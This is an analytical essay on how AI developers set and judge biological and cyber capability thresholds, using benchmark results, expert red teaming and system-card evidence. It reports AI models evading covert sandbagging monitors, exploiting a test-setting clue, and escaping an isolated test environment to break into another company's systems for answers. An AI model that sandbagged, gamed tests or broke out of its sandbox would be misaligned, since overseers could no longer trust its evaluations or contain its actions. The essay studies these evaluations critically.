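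Companies need to be able to correct a bad definition, and Mowshowitz agrees that a rule nobody could relax would have to be weak. But Anthropic could have kept "significantly help" as an intermediate level and added "functionally substitute" above it. It would then have had to say openly whether its models met the older condition and which safeguards that required.

### The judgments on Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2

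When it released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. These two statements are compatible under the newer wording, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its best scientist, but they are hard to reconcile under the older wording unless the help did not extend to novel weapons.

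For Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic relied heavily on expert red teaming, in which specialists tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and then rated its help from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant no help beyond textbooks and simple searches, and 4 meant rare insights that only a world-leading expert could offer. No specialist gave the model a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, for help that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a 0.

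Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows to use the model to design a new or enhanced biological agent. The model contributed a lot to the choice of target and approach, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible because of gaps in the protocols and logistics. Across the exercises, testers reported that the model kept returning to the same design however they prompted it, and that some of its figures for doses and yields were guesses. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce specialists because its original ideas were weak, its strategic judgment was poor, and it made errors that only an expert would catch. Anthropic still applied the broader restrictions on dual-use biology research that it had chosen for Mythos 5.

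These weaknesses bear directly on the current CB-2 threshold. A team without a top specialist needs help identifying its bad ideas, and a model that reassures people until they challenge it does this poorly. However, the experts rated most of the scenarios they developed with the model as feasible, which is less reassuring, although their own knowledge partly accounts for this.

Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but they criticised how Anthropic reached that conclusion. They objected first to the number of experts, which may have been fewer than ten, with only three for chemistry. A small panel is a particular problem when the reassuring result is that nobody gave the top score of 4. If one in five qualified experts would have given the model a 4, a panel of three would include none of them about half the time, compared with 11 per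 cent of the time for a panel of ten.

The reviewers also suspected poor elicitation, meaning that the testers may not have brought out the model's full ability. One automated test compared the model with 57 skilled people at predicting and designing the behaviour of RNA sequences. The people could spend two to three hours on the task. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, which cost about $50 at the public price. A specialist's time would cost several hundred dollars, and the reviewers estimated that the people had between two and ten times the model's resources. Because models often do better on hard problems with a larger budget, the reviewers wanted Anthropic to raise the limit or show how the score changes with it.

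This criticism undermines one test more than the overall conclusion. Testers found the faults in the model's judgment during its long conversations with experts, and more computing time might not have fixed them. But the criticism matters for later models, because evaluators will need good automated tests once developers release models faster than experts can assess them.

The third objection was that no independent body had assessed the chemical and biological risk. Outside experts took part in Anthropic's exercises, and the evaluation group METR examined the model's ability to do AI research. But Anthropic disclosed no comparable assessment of biology and chemistry by outsiders with access to the unpublished evidence. The reviewers considered this a serious gap because so much of the judgment was subjective and Anthropic itself was so uncertain.

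Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and again judged that the model does not reach CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main biology results from the system card. In an exercise on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants thought that without the model, the task would have been impossible in the 16 hours allowed. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best one came from a team of phage experts. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

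The model is therefore saving people more time but not yet making them skilled enough to do without a specialist. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic has not explained what result would have changed it. The complaint is fair, because although a feasibility score of 3 seems comfortably low, nobody outside the company knows whether 5 would have been too high. He also isn't convinced that these methods would give advance warning of a model that does cross the threshold.

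### Gradual abilities and sudden rules

A model's ability grows by degrees, but a threshold divides models into two groups. Models that score 0.79 and 0.81 on a virology task are nearly the same, and chance could reverse their order in a second run. If the threshold falls between those scores, it seems arbitrary to require expensive safeguards for only one of them.

Many sensible rules draw a sharp line between nearly identical cases. A machine tool that positions to within 30 micrometres is barely different from one that positions to within 31, but exporters need to know which one requires a licence.

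Developers can also change safeguards gradually. Google DeepMind added its tracked level, which has lighter requirements, to deal with significant harm below the critical level. It also sets alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. Anthropic restricted dual-use biology in Mythos 5 and 5.1 without concluding that either had reached CB-2. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. This flexibility makes thresholds less arbitrary but also less binding, since a company can withdraw a safeguard that its own rules never required.

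The vague wording is harder to defend. OpenAI gives figures for severe harm (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage), but not for how much assistance counts as "meaningful". Anthropic does not say how much help is "significant". Google DeepMind admits that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing.

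Numerical thresholds alone would not solve this. Amazon's numerical definition of material uplift can miss a fivefold increase in the chance of success when that chance starts small, and CoCom's precise measure of computer performance soon stopped tracking what mattered. A developer could keep a threshold's broad wording and publish, before each round of tests, which results would lead it to conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. It could revise these criteria as tests improve, and outsiders could see when it did.

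The conflict of interest remains because developers decide internally how to apply their own frameworks. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. At Google DeepMind, if a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges it still far from the critical level, the response may include changing the threshold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the framework's tracked levels but criticises its reliance on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

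Developers can reply that they have the best evidence, including versions of their models without refusal training and records that they could not safely publish. Publishing definitions also constrains them, since critics could object to the new CB-2 wording only because Anthropic had disclosed the change. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish their safety frameworks, although companies are still largely free to choose their own thresholds. Companies will also sometimes accept restrictions on a product without proof that they are necessary, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

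That last example may not be a good guide to higher thresholds. Anthropic says it could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, but that stronger ones may be impossible for one company to implement alone. A developer will be more tempted to decide that a model falls just short of a threshold when crossing it means delaying a release or halting development. Outside review would be most useful in those cases. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an external review of the company's risk reports, but The Next Web noted in August 2026 that the trust had not done so.

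## Benchmarks as evidence of capability growth

Much of the evidence about whether a model has reached a threshold comes from benchmarks. These tests need no human participants, so a developer can run them before release and repeat them on the next model. Rising scores are evidence that models are improving, although a score measures only how often a model gives the answer the test-writers wanted.

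OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, gives enough figures to show how OpenAI went from scores to a decision. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology and chemistry, which covers helping novices with known threats, but not as Critical, which covers new threats.

### Four tests of laboratory know-how

OpenAI hypothesizes that wet-lab skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for a novice, so all four of its tests for the High level consist of questions about laboratory work.

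The virology questions are the Virology Capabilities Test that Zhang and colleagues gave to novices. They come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each of the 322 questions describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements. The model earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 questions, each of which presents a published protocol with a serious error added and describes the result. The model must then give the remedy.

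The tacit knowledge test has 60 multiple-choice questions on what people usually learn by doing the work or from someone who has. For TroubleshootingBench, PhD scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves, with three questions about mistakes in each.

| Test | Raw score | Refusal-adjusted score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
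| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

Three of the thresholds are roughly the score that only the best fifth of experts reached. The fourth, for the tacit knowledge test, is the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. All four therefore compare the model with experts, and no one has found that novices become dangerous once a model reaches any of them. The comparison groups were also small. Only 12 scientists took TroubleshootingBench, so its threshold depends on the two or three who did best.

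Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds on the adjusted scores. OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat the model as High, and added that further wet-lab trials might change this conclusion.

### How to score a refusal

The raw score counts refusals as wrong answers, while OpenAI's adjusted score counts them as right. On three of the tests, Astra falls on the same side of the threshold under both scores, but on the tacit knowledge test its raw score is well below the threshold and its adjusted score is well above it.

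The gap on that test is 16 of the 60 questions. Astra answered 38 correctly and needed 48, so it would have reached the threshold if it knew the answers to at least ten of the 16 refused questions. Guessing among four options would give about four correct answers. If Astra gave ordinary answers to the other 44 questions, it got 86 per cent of them right, and at that rate it would know about 14 of the 16. The adjusted verdict is therefore probably correct, unless the refused questions were much harder than the rest.

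Adjusted scores are a poor measure of capability growth because a model that refused every question would score 100 per cent. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the largest jumps in its reported scores mostly to safety training rather than new ability.

SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out of the calculation. This avoids giving credit for refusals, but the remaining questions may be unrepresentative. Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's test about human pathogens, but it refused more than 90 per cent of the questions and was scored only on the rest. A model may also refuse a task and still supply part of the solution, as GPT-5.5 often did when SecureBio tested it in April 2026. On one protein-design task, it stated a refusal in every run and still earned marks.

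A helpful-only model, which has no refusal training, removes most of this difficulty. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which covers OpenAI's next flagship, shows why one is needed. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early variant refused 2.1 per cent of requests on a test about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. OpenAI then provided an updated variant that refused all of them. A raw score would have fallen to zero within weeks, although the underlying model was the same.

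### Predicting experiments as a proxy for design

For the Critical level, OpenAI wants to know whether a model could help an expert design something new and highly dangerous. It can't test this directly, so it asks the model to predict the results of experiments scientists have already done. Someone who could reliably predict such results would need less trial and error in the laboratory.

In one task, the model predicts which altered protein shells for a gene therapy virus will package successfully. In another, it predicts how single changes affect the function of a well-studied human protein. A third concerns the entry of harmless test viruses carrying bat coronavirus proteins into cells with receptors from various mammals. In the last, the model is given a record of how bacteria-infecting viruses and pieces of bacterial DNA have evolved together, and predicts which mutations will appear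 next.

| Prediction task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra (best result) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-therapy virus shells | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Changes to a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Entry into cells | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of viruses and bacterial DNA (lower is better) | – | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The first row is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts all the variants in the right order, whereas the second is the share of the variation in the measurements that the predictions explain. Astra fell short on every task. It barely improved on its predecessor except with the human protein, and even that improvement is uncertain, because the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35, lower than the version with refusal training.

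OpenAI set the thresholds for the last three tasks through rounds of internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. For the evolution task, it also used a simple statistical forecast based on which genes and positions had mutated repeatedly in other samples. It based the threshold for virus shells on less specific guidance from internal and outside experts. OpenAI calls the approach preliminary and acknowledges that these thresholds are difficult to set.

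The survey cannot settle much by itself. Even an expert on proteins may have no way to tell whether explaining 50 or 60 per cent of the variation would be enough to help design a weapon, since nobody has measured how the two are related. On three of the tasks, Astra is far enough from the threshold that a moderate error in setting it would not matter. The virus-shell result is closer, and both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would have exceeded the threshold if the experts had set it at 0.5.

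### Errors that hide ability

OpenAI concluded that Astra falls short of the Critical level, so the most worrying errors are those that make a model look weaker than it is.

Weak elicitation can make test results understate what a model can do. OpenAI tried several kinds of prompting and supporting software, but describes its results as a lower bound because further training, longer runs or better tools could improve them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares software-engineering agents that used the best outside scaffolds (software that gives a model tools or divides up its work) with the best models in a minimal setup. In late 2024, the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent. Such gains are more likely on the prediction tasks, where a model has to choose and run analysis tools, than on multiple-choice questions.

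A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. To test whether Astra could do this, OpenAI told it to. On 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell by the same amount. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a program that read their written reasoning flagged nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. One layer of OpenAI's ordinary monitoring system caught almost none from either model. The company concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly.

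That is evidence of an ability to sandbag, but not of a tendency to do so. AISI had detected no model sandbagging on its own initiative in its test runs up to late 2025. But a hidden loss of 16 points would be enough to change a verdict. Adding 16 points to Astra's adjusted score on ProtocolQA would raise it from 45 to 61 per cent, past the threshold of 54.

### Errors that exaggerate ability

Contamination can instead inflate scores, because a model may remember questions or answers from its training data without being able to solve similar problems. Developers guard against this with unpublished material, as OpenAI did for the tacit knowledge test, TroubleshootingBench and its three new prediction tasks. The human protein needed extra care because scientists have published so much about it. OpenAI gave the model measurements for about half of the 411 changes and kept the well-studied ones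 out of the set the model had to predict.

ProtocolQA is more exposed to contamination because it uses published protocols and adapts questions from an existing benchmark, which Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes as testing whether AI can be a useful research assistant in biology. Yet it is the only one of the four High tests on which Astra fell below the threshold. Contamination may still have raised that score, but it doesn't explain why Astra did so well on the others. Keeping questions private, however, prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes.

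Clues left in a test can also raise a score. One test that OpenAI has now retired gave the model five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target. Exactly one would, but the model was not supposed to know that. Some interim versions of the model worked it out from the name of a setting in the test environment, which contained the phrase "single_true". Even for someone who knows nothing about proteins, knowing that exactly one candidate is correct raises the chance of a correct guess from about 3 per cent (one in 31 possible selections) to 20 per cent.

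Astra scored zero on that test, down from 7.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An informed guesser would have done better, so the zero probably has more to do with how many candidates Astra selected than with what it knew. OpenAI found the clue only when it read transcripts, which is a good reason to read them for low scores as well as high ones.

Models have also tried to find the answers to tests. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* reports that during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company's systems to obtain solutions. No one has reported anything comparable in a biology test, but agents taking those tests also have tools, and some have web access.

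A flawed answer key can make a model's score too high or too low. OpenAI retired a DNA-design test because it used a specialised prediction program, rather than laboratory measurements, to determine which designs were best. As language models improve, a model might raise its score by reproducing the program's mistakes, and it could lose marks for a design that would work better in practice.

### Saturation and item response theory

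A test stops measuring improvement once models answer nearly every question correctly. OpenAI thinks the tacit knowledge test may have reached this point, since Astra's adjusted score of 90 per cent leaves only six questions for a better model to gain. It also thinks TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation, even though Astra's adjusted score was only 63 per cent. A test can stop being useful well below 100 per cent if the remaining questions are ambiguous or the answer key is wrong, but OpenAI does not say whether that is the reason here.

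Scores on a saturated benchmark understate capability growth, but they do not make a model look safe. They show only that the model can do the tasks on the test. A developer that relies on a saturated test may therefore keep treating every new model as High without learning whether the latest one is much more capable than the last.

Individual questions saturate before the whole test does. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts a question as saturated once the three strongest models in a comparison group answer it correctly on the first attempt. An average score combines these questions with ones that still distinguish between strong models.

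Item response theory, a method from the study of human exams, can separate the difficulty of each task from the ability of each model by estimating both together. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains why a task's failure rate alone is not enough to measure its difficulty. Suppose two of four weak models solve one task, and two of four strong models solve another. Both tasks have a failure rate of 50 per cent, but the second is harder.

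In the simplest version, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty b with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50 per cent. A computer estimates both numbers by starting with guesses for every model and task, then adjusting them until the predicted successes match the real ones as closely as possible. Only the differences between the numbers affect the predictions, so researchers can set the zero of the scale anywhere.

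Suppose this procedure gives an older model an ability of 0 and a newer one an ability of 2.

| Task | Difficulty | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −3 | 95% | 99% |
| Medium | 1 | 27% | 73% |
| Very hard | 6 | 0.2% | 2% |

The newer model is better by the same amount on every task, but the improvement is obvious only on the medium one. If a benchmark had 90 easy tasks and ten medium ones, the average would rise from 88 to 97 per cent, and more than half of the increase would come from the ten medium tasks. A benchmark of only very hard tasks would show almost no growth until models could solve some of them, and then the score would climb quickly.

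Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND applied the method to biology in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (August 2026). They found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models, but a group of harder tasks still does. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks. A small rise in an average score may therefore hide a much larger rise on the tasks that matter most for misuse. However, the link to risk is still a theoretical judgment, and estimating a task's difficulty doesn't show that it is a bottleneck for an attacker.

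The results could also reduce the work of testing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applied the method to 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and found that 1 to 3 per cent of the questions were enough to predict a model's performance. If dual-use biology benchmarks contain as much repetition, evaluators could drop most of the old questions and put the effort into writing harder ones.

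*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that the method usually treats results on different questions as independent once the model's ability and the questions' difficulty are known, an assumption that may not hold for AI benchmarks. TroubleshootingBench is a likely example, because a model that misunderstands one procedure may get all three questions about it wrong. The simplest version of the method also gives each model a single ability, so it can't represent a model that gets better at one kind of biology and worse at another.

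### Results from outside evaluators

SecureBio's results suggest that this does happen. SecureBio has tested four successive OpenAI models on its own benchmarks. The human pathogens test covers practical work with viruses that experts consider especially open to misuse, and World-Class Biology tests knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and its other assessments, including one that OpenAI summarised in the Astra card, give the following scores.

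| Model (2026) | Virology | Human pathogens | World-Class Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | 52.0% | 64.7% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | 54% | 66.5% | 67.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 57.8% | 65.9% | 61.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | about 61% | slightly higher | lower |

The virology score rose with every model, by about nine points in seven months. The human pathogens score hardly moved, and the score on specialist knowledge rose sharply and then fell. SecureBio describes the latest results as mixed changes rather than a distinct step up in biological ability. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in biology and chemistry, the same rating it gave GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

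These scores exclude refused questions, and the models tested differ slightly from the public versions, so a difference of one or two points means little. Hints in the wording of the questions probably do not explain the virology trend. SecureBio wrote a second edition of the test that is harder to answer from such hints, and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.7 per cent on it, almost the same as on the original.

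Comparison with experts has become less informative. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025), a talk by a SecureBio researcher, takes as its starting point GPT-4o, which matched the median virologist on the virology test. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test. All the recent models also score far above OpenAI's threshold of 31 per cent, so exceeding it no longer distinguishes them.

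SecureBio also gives models longer tasks as agents. GPT-6 Astra was the first model tested to generate usable protein designs within the time and computing limits. On the test about evading DNA suppliers' checks, by contrast, the helpful-only versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra all scored between 70 and 73 per cent. GPT-6 Astra produced the first answer to earn full marks on both criteria, but reviewers doubted that the answer would be efficient and reliable in practice.

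The trend report that the UK's AISI published in December 2025 goes back further, covering models released from 2022 to October 2025. Experts with doctorates scored 38 per cent on AISI's private set of biology questions. Models from 2022 did about 40 per cent worse than the experts, and the best models of 2025 did about 60 per cent better. Models first produced feasible laboratory protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed in a wet lab that some of these were feasible. By mid-2025, models had also overtaken experts at answering questions about photographs of experiments, such as questions that involve identifying colonies in a dish.

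On troubleshooting, the best models scored almost 90 per cent higher than experts, whose baseline in biology was 44 per cent, which implies a score of roughly 83 per cent. A perfect score would be only 127 per cent above the baseline, so the models' measured lead over experts must soon level off even if they keep improving as fast as before. The report also found that models could retrieve the sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but often failed to join them in the right order. Novices and their models had similar trouble assembling DNA in the 2025 wet-lab trial.

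AISI and SecureBio have since built a test called ReproBAIT. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (AISI, 2026) explains that some developers publish only partial information about specialised biological AI tools, in part to limit misuse. If an agent can rebuild a tool from that information, withholding the tool offers less protection. GPT-6 Astra's helpful-only version reached 83 per cent of the original tools' performance on six tasks, compared with 69 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra reached between 78 and 107 per cent, depending on the task, so it sometimes outperformed the published tool.

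### From right answers to useful help

Even an accurate score on a well-made test may be a poor guide to danger, because the test is only a proxy and can overstate or understate the risk. The High tests probably exaggerate the help a novice would get, since an expert has already described the problem. OpenAI argues that its protein task is more constrained than open-ended design, so poor performance may indicate that the model lacks the harder skill. That is plausible, but a model that predicts measurements badly might still help an expert by finding relevant papers or running specialised software, and low scores on these tasks could then understate that help.

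The 2025 wet-lab trial is a rare check on what good benchmark scores mean in practice. By that year, every frontier model AISI tested could beat experts at troubleshooting questions. Yet Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and confirmed that the models often gave wrong advice, even about the method for joining DNA fragments. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice of this kind. Rising benchmark scores therefore seem to have accompanied a real improvement in advice, but models outscored experts before their advice was dependable.

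Some newer tests are closer to actual scientific research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another test, by Sequitur Research, the model carries out a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms. The first test can detect only large differences between models because it has only 21 experiments. The simulation leaves out much of the physical work that novices failed at in the wet-lab trial.

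## Cybersecurity: the same skill for attack and defence

Cybersecurity evaluators can watch a model do something very close to the real task, because a test computer can run the same browser that millions of people use. A simulated laboratory, by contrast, leaves out much of what makes an experiment difficult. Evaluators find it harder to decide whether a model's success is a cause for concern, because finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it.

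Attackers and defenders also share the next step. A security researcher who has found a flaw usually writes a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the flaw is real, such as a file that crashes the program. The program's developers use it to confirm the report and to check that their patch works. An attacker can use it as the start of an exploit, which takes advantage of the flaw to do something useful to the attacker, such as take control of the machine. Defenders use exploits too, both to test whether a company's systems can be broken into and to decide which flaws to repair first.

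### Four differences from biology

In the earlier four-stage calculation, an attacker who could not obtain the materials had no chance of success, however good the model was. Cyberattacks have no materials stage, and the nearest equivalent is access to the target, which is easy to get if the target is connected to the internet or if anyone can download the software.

A computer can also check the work, so no expert has to judge it. An evaluator can run a proof of concept against the flawed and repaired versions of a program, and count it as a success if only the flawed version fails. Developers can use the same kind of check in training, by rewarding a model each time its code works. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview to its general strength in coding and reasoning, so developers who try to make a model better at programming may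 also make it better at hacking. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, models' scores rose from under 20 per cent at the beginning of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

Quick checks also make it easy to retry, which was the assumption for software in the earlier calculation. A model can make 50 attempts at the same time, while a biologist might need years to make that many.

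The last difference is that far more people have a good reason to ask for help with cybersecurity. Almost every organisation runs software that somebody has to keep secure, whereas few people need help with a dangerous virus, so a developer can block much of virology with only modest inconvenience to everyone else. Security work can also remove a danger in a way that is rarely possible in biology, because a patch closes a flaw to every attacker once users install it.

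### From Mythos Preview to Astra

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted defenders to have a head start. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

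The head start was short. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI soon publicly released GPT-5.5, which had comparable or slightly better cyber skills. In late May, Anthropic was still arguing that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models.

According to Anthropic, a US export control directive also suspended all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were released in June. But by October, qualifying security professionals could use the next version, Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 followed in November and was better still at finding flaws, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

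OpenAI took a different course with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Since that level requires safeguards even during development, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model meets the threshold. By then, OpenAI had delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks.

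OpenAI released Astra two days later, with its most advanced cyber abilities open only to a small group of testers. Anthropic had kept a whole model from the public, while OpenAI tried to withhold only one skill, which makes its safeguards far more important. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged these limits would also stop some organisations from doing legitimate security work.

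### The evidence that Astra is Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

1. With no human help, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity.
2. Given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

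A hardened system has extra protections, so that a single flaw is usually not enough to take it over.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, even at its lowest reasoning-effort setting. The benchmark covers 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome. The model receives a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it, and earns marks for increasingly powerful exploits over five attempts. OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated the score. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used a different published V8 flaw that it had memorised.

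OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the program much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less text. It also discovered two zero-days and used them in its exploits. Memorization cannot explain these results. However, all 20 flaws were in one piece of software, and the model was again given a description of each.

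The strongest evidence comes from two tests in which nobody told Astra where to look. OpenAI gave it the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's kernel (its core), ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents. Human experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into a working attack. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system test, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

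Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges that involve real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. It also solved nine of ten long simulated attacks at least once, while Sol solved six. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest class.

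### Does "Critical" fit a model that failed on fully hardened targets?

Both of OpenAI's conditions mention hardened targets, so Irregular's result seems to contradict the rating. Part of the conflict may be over the meaning of "hardened". OpenAI uses the word for the browser and operating system in its tests, but it has withheld their names and configurations to protect users, so outsiders can't tell whether Irregular would have called them fully hardened. Irregular's failures may also partly reflect weaker elicitation, because its test environments had no connection to the public internet, while OpenAI allowed web access and dozens of helpers.

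The word "many" in the first condition is a bigger problem, because OpenAI has described success against only two hardened systems. Irregular's results add a wide range of real products, but the condition requires hardened systems, and these products were not fully hardened. For the second condition, simulated attacks are only indirect evidence about real targets. The published evidence fits OpenAI's August statement, that it could not rule out the Critical level, better than its September statement that Astra meets it.

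That criticism applies to the wording but not to the decision, because waiting until a model had broken into a long list of hardened systems would have meant applying the safeguards too late. The rating also counts somewhat against the worry that a developer will always find its model just short of a threshold when crossing it would delay a release, because OpenAI accepted a delay on evidence it could have called inconclusive.

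Irregular's finding may also be out of date. On 1 December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest range, a simulated network in which a model must carry out a multi-step attack. AISI had not planted a flaw in this range, so the models had to find their own way through. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told all organisations to reconsider their risks.

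### What Project Glasswing found and what people fixed

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access, is the largest public trial of these skills in defence. After one month, its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

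Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and which often depend on volunteer maintainers. By 2 November, the results looked like this:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates reported by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people outside Anthropic | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Listed as reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Listed as fixed | 217 |

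The figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the ratio of fixes to findings "a staggering failure". VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, found that Anthropic's total grew by nearly 12,000 candidates in two months, while the number marked as fixed grew by 15.

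Dividing the 217 patches by the 37,966 candidates is misleading, because nobody had yet reviewed most of the candidates or sent them to someone who could fix them. The 217 is also probably too low. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a different Anthropic count of 629 confirmed patches. Even that is only about one in eight of the flaws reported to maintainers. In May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly so they had time to write patches.

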